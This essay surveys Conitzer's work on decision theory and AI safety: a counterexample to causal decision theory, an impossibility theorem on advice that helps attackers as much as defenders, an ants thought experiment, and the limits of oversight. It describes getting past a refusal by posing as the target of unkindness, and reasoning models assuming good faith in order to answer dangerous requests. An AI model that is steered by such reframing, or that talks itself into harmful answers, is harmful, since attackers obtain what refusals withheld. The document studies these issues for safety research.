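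The background is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A highly accurate predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box, and has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the clear one behind. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since the contents are already fixed, and usually leaves with $1,000, while an evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box and usually leaves with $1,000,000. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the closed box was already empty when they chose, so taking the clear box as well left them $1,000 better off.

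Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a causal decision theorist pays even though he could decline and lose nothing. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he knows this.

The causal decision theorist reasons that his choice can't change what is already in the boxes. He knows the seller left at most one box empty, so he must think at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents.

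But the seller predicts the buyer's choice correctly three times out of four, and then the chosen box is empty. On average, the box holds $0.75 and the buyer loses $0.25. He can work this out as soon as he has paid, whereas an evidential decision theorist works it out beforehand and buys nothing.

The loss can also be certain. Suppose that the day before the sale, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The causal decision theorist knows that he'll buy a box tomorrow and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

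### Can causal decision theory be saved?

One reply is that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the coin, the box he picks holds $3 half the time and he gains 50 cents on average. This works against a seller who can only predict, but a seller who could see him toss the coin might empty both boxes. Orthodox causal decision theory also doesn't require him to use a coin. Without one, he can lose money even to a seller who is right only 55% of the time. If she puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, he will still expect a profit but will lose about 5 cents on average.

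The reply is weakest for computer programs, which are the agents the lab studies. If a program uses no randomness and the seller has its code, she can run it and see what it will do. Anyone defending the reply would have to say that such a program can't follow causal decision theory, which Oesterheld and Conitzer reasonably find hard to accept.

Another proposal is to follow whatever policy one would have committed to in advance. That saves the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel. It doesn't help with the original sale, which involves only one decision.

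The best reply seems to be to change how the buyer handles uncertainty. He could keep several sets of probabilities in mind instead of one, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He then judges each option by the probabilities that make it look worst. Neither box then looks worth $1, so he buys nothing and loses no money. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that leaves him $1,000 better off whatever the closed box contains, so he keeps the central idea of causal decision theory. The drawback is that he turns down both $1 boxes while believing that at least one of them holds $3, and some philosophers think a rational person should always accept one of two such complementary bets.

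Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample" to the orthodox theory, and list this repair among the substantial changes that might rescue it. Their assessment seems about right for agents whose behaviour others can predict, but it doesn't follow that evidential decision theory is correct. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay in advance to commit herself to taking only one, but would take both if she hadn't managed to commit.

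## Impossibility results and thought experiments in AI safety

Conitzer has continued to combine philosophy with technical research since the Oxford post ended, partly through a second centre at Carnegie Mellon called Conceptual Research on Safe AI, or CoRe Safe AI. According to its home page, early work on AI safety dealt either with the machines of the day, such as the first self-driving cars, or with abstract agents that nobody had built. Researchers can now experiment on very capable systems, and the centre wants theory to draw on the results. It also wants to identify problems that today's systems don't yet have, which researchers could miss if they studied only those systems.

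Conitzer's slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, list both the lab and the centre among his affiliations. They give him no title at the centre, and its home page names no director, so he belongs to it but may not run it. Carnegie Mellon University's profile *Aydin Mohseni* identifies another member, a philosopher who uses game theory to study agency and value learning in AI. The centre's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The funder has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

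### The unkind coworker

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) starts from a familiar trick for getting around an AI system's refusals. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked as someone who suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and wanted to know what to look out for, it listed tactics such as correcting a person publicly on small things. An unkind person can therefore get the list by posing as the target.

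When they explained the problem and asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person, the model replied that this was impossible but it could get close. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a manager. This advice is more useful to a target than to a bully, but it may help the target less than the full list would have. Mattsson and colleagues used game theory to find out whether a better assistant could avoid this tradeoff.

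In their model a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game once, so whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI without that limitation gives advice. The attacker can compute at least as well as the defender, and the two have no secret code or other private information that would make the advice useful to only one of them. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the AI can't meet all of these conditions:

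- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the defender learns enough to compute her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to compute his.
- **No situational awareness:** the advice is the same whoever receives it.

Non-maximal harmfulness is a weak requirement, which makes the result stronger. Public advice that fully helps the defender in every game also fully helps the attacker in every game.

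The proof works because you can work out one side's best strategy from the other's. Suppose a guard can protect one of three rooms and a thief can enter one. The thief gets nothing from a guarded room, but takes $6 from room A, $3 from room B or $1 from room C if it is unguarded. The guard should protect A two-thirds of the time, B one-third of the time and C never. The thief can then expect an average of $2 from A, $2 from B and $1 from C.

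A thief who learns this plan should ignore room C and divide his attempts between A and B so that the guard gains nothing by favouring either room. If he enters A with probability q, a guard in A loses 3(1 − q) on average and a guard in B loses 6q. These are equal when q = 1/3, so he should enter A a third of the time and B two-thirds.

The hard part was working out which rooms mattered, and he could get that from the guard's plan. In larger games too, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy only has to solve some linear equations to find his own. (The proof excludes games with certain kinds of ties, but almost all games have none.) So if advice lets the defender compute her best strategy, an attacker who receives the same advice can compute hers and then his own.

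A computer can find the best strategies in any zero-sum game reasonably fast. The problem is "hard" only in the sense that researchers don't believe splitting the work among many processors can speed it up enormously, as it can with linear equations. Few real attackers have exactly that limitation, so Mattsson and colleagues add a game in which the attacker's problem is hard in the more usual sense.

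In this game the defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker's best strategy depends on whether the strengths can be split evenly. An even split is possible with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, for example, but not with 4, 1 and 1. Deciding whether one is possible is NP-complete in general. But if an even split exists, the defender's best strategy uses it two-thirds of the time, so anyone who sees that strategy can tell whether there is one.

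The theorem also measures harm by what the attacker can work out, not by the damage he does. A guard who follows her best plan never loses more than $2 on average, however much the thief knows. If the advice is public, she loses only the chance that he will choose room C by mistake. The result is more worrying for people who don't get or follow the advice but face an attacker who does.

### What a designer could give up

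A designer can meet any two of the conditions by dropping the third. If the designer drops the requirement that everyone gets the same advice, they need some way to tell users apart. AI companies already do this when they offer their newest models only to approved organisations. An assistant could also ask questions that a real target could easily answer, such as how earlier incidents had felt. But an attacker can invent answers or behave well until they get the valuable advice, and closer checks reduce users' privacy.

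A model may also assume good faith too readily. Conitzer's slides include a finding by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach that some reasoning models, after harmless training in mathematics or code, reasoned their way into answering dangerous requests, for example by assuming that someone who wanted to steal credit card details was a security professional. A small amount of safety training prevented this.

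A designer could instead make the advice less precise, so that neither side can compute its best strategy. Honest users would then get worse answers, and competition pushes companies to make advice more precise. The remaining option is to help attackers fully. That may be tolerable for unkindness at the office, but for weapons or serious hacking, restricting who gets the advice seems better.

The tradeoff is sometimes milder when the AI has better information rather than more computing power. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. Each side wins half the time if the AI gives no advice or tells everyone everything. If it announces only the situations that favour the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time.

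But an AI that tries to help can also do damage. In another of their examples, which isn't zero-sum, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. If an AI helping the defender can prove which she is, it will do so whenever she is strong, since this deters the attack and raises her payoff to 3. The attacker therefore concludes that she is weak when the AI reveals nothing, and makes a major attack that leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, so she would be better off if the AI could commit to never revealing whether she is strong or weak.

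### Humans who serve ants

All of these games assume that everyone knows what would help the defender. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI, Conitzer asks what help would mean if AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Such an AI would have options that no human could think of, so no human can give an example of one. He therefore imagines that ants had somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and writes short memoirs in the voices of seven of these humans.

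In the first memoir, humans build bridges for an ant colony and spear anteaters, but they have never studied disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start to die. In the next, humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on vast farms and release them beside the ants. Ants could not have foreseen this or understood an explanation of it.

Three tighter sets of rules prevent the farms, but many colonies die under each. One group of humans studies disease in its spare time but may act only in the old ways. A second may only give the ants information, but ants can't understand infection. A third may do only things that ants would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal.

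In the sixth memoir, humans may do anything except alter the anthill. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, while the ants can never leave Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. The council's question may have no correct answer, because an ant that could understand it would be a very different creature.

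Any rule simple enough for ants to follow also forbids much of what would help them most, but without such a rule the humans have to rely on their own judgement of what is good for ants. Conitzer suggests that aligning an AI of this kind may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. For example, if there are objective facts about right and wrong, the AI might discover them and act on them, but if there are none, people have less reason to trust its judgement. He doesn't think this makes the task hopeless, since computer scientists often find good approximate solutions to NP-complete problems.

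The chapter assumes a gap between AI and humans as wide as the one between humans and ants, but Conitzer discusses several reasons the real gap might be narrower. AI might become only somewhat smarter than the best human experts, so that people could still follow its reasoning with effort and help. It might be dangerous because of its speed or engineering skill while understanding some things less well than people do. Or it might know everything about the physical world except what it is like to be human, so people would still have something to tell it. Of these possibilities, he is least convinced that AI will soon run out of room to improve, given how recently humans evolved.

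### Feedback on decisions people can't follow

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) applies the same worry to AI that designs better AI, which then does the same. He sees three levels of outcome if the process really took off. AI might become much better at what it already does on computers. It might also run factories and robots in ways that people could still understand. Or it might think in concepts that people lack, so they couldn't give it useful feedback even if it asked. He compares this to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but that doesn't help much in choosing a country.

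This is also why he doubts that AI can take over alignment research completely. People would still have to build the AI that does the research, and this would be their last chance to get alignment right. He thinks they are unlikely to do it well while they have so little idea which outcome to prepare for.

People can still give AI systems feedback. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents trained their own models, and each agent then received between 213 and 276 head-to-head comparisons involving its model, which it could use to improve the model. But judging a chatbot's answers is more like making a small everyday choice than a major one, such as choosing a country.

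Conitzer doubts the reply that humans, unlike dogs, can eventually understand everything, because people still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work. Predicting experiments may not be enough for understanding. He imagines an alien that could predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics yet never think of the wheel.

A stronger reply is that people can check claims they could not work out themselves. A colour-blind woman can test a friend's claim that two balls, which look identical to her, differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Computer scientists hope to supervise AI in a similar way. Roth's graduate course *Mathematical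 Foundations of AI Alignment* lists "AI debate and interactive verification" under oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

This shows that useful feedback doesn't always require full understanding, but the woman knew what question to ask. Methods like hers can establish whether a claim is true, while Conitzer's hardest cases are about whether people would want an outcome they have no concepts to describe. People could refuse anything they can't check, but they would then miss out on benefits, as the ants did when they went without the antifungal.

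### Two parties and one button

Conitzer also uses game theory to ask why anyone would start such a process. Two parties each decide whether to press a button. Pressing brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it and expected damage of r to both. If both press, the damage may add up to 2r, or it may stay at r because one disaster would ruin everything anyway. Working through the payoffs gives these results:

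| Expected damage | If the damage adds up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **r below 1/2** | Both press and both gain | Both press and both gain |
| **r between 1/2 and 1** | Both press and both lose | Both press and both gain |
| **r above 1** | Neither presses | Either both press or neither does |

Only the middle case with added damage is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer compares the bottom right-hand case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well too, because the house could burn down anyway. But if neither does, neither has a reason to start. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of these neighbours only needs to trust the other to hold back.

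Conitzer thinks the actual damage probably lies between the two columns. He also doubts that anyone can yet estimate r, since researchers haven't worked out which of his three levels to expect.

### Oxford's part

The ants chapter has the clearest connection to Oxford, because Conitzer's preprint lists both the lab and the institute as his affiliations. It cites work from 2025, so he finished it in the last year of his Oxford post or later. The affiliation doesn't show that anyone else at the institute worked on the chapter, and none of the three funders he thanks is part of Oxford.

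Any of the volume's three editors may have invited Conitzer to contribute. The Institute for Ethics in AI lists John Zerilli as a research associate. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon with an affiliation in philosophy, according to the Neubauer Collegium, a research centre in Chicago. Conitzer thanks the third editor, Sven Nyholm, for detailed comments.

The impossibility theorem has no visible connection to Oxford. Eleven of its fourteen authors are at Carnegie Mellon, and none lists an Oxford affiliation. The first author, Ida Mattsson, is a doctoral student whose interests include AI alignment, decision theory and logic, according to Carnegie Mellon's profile.

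Conitzer's recent slides cite the theorem, so they date from October 2026 or later. Unlike his slides on moral AI, they list only Carnegie Mellon. That is consistent with his departure, but it doesn't rule out informal work with people in Oxford, which a title slide wouldn't show.
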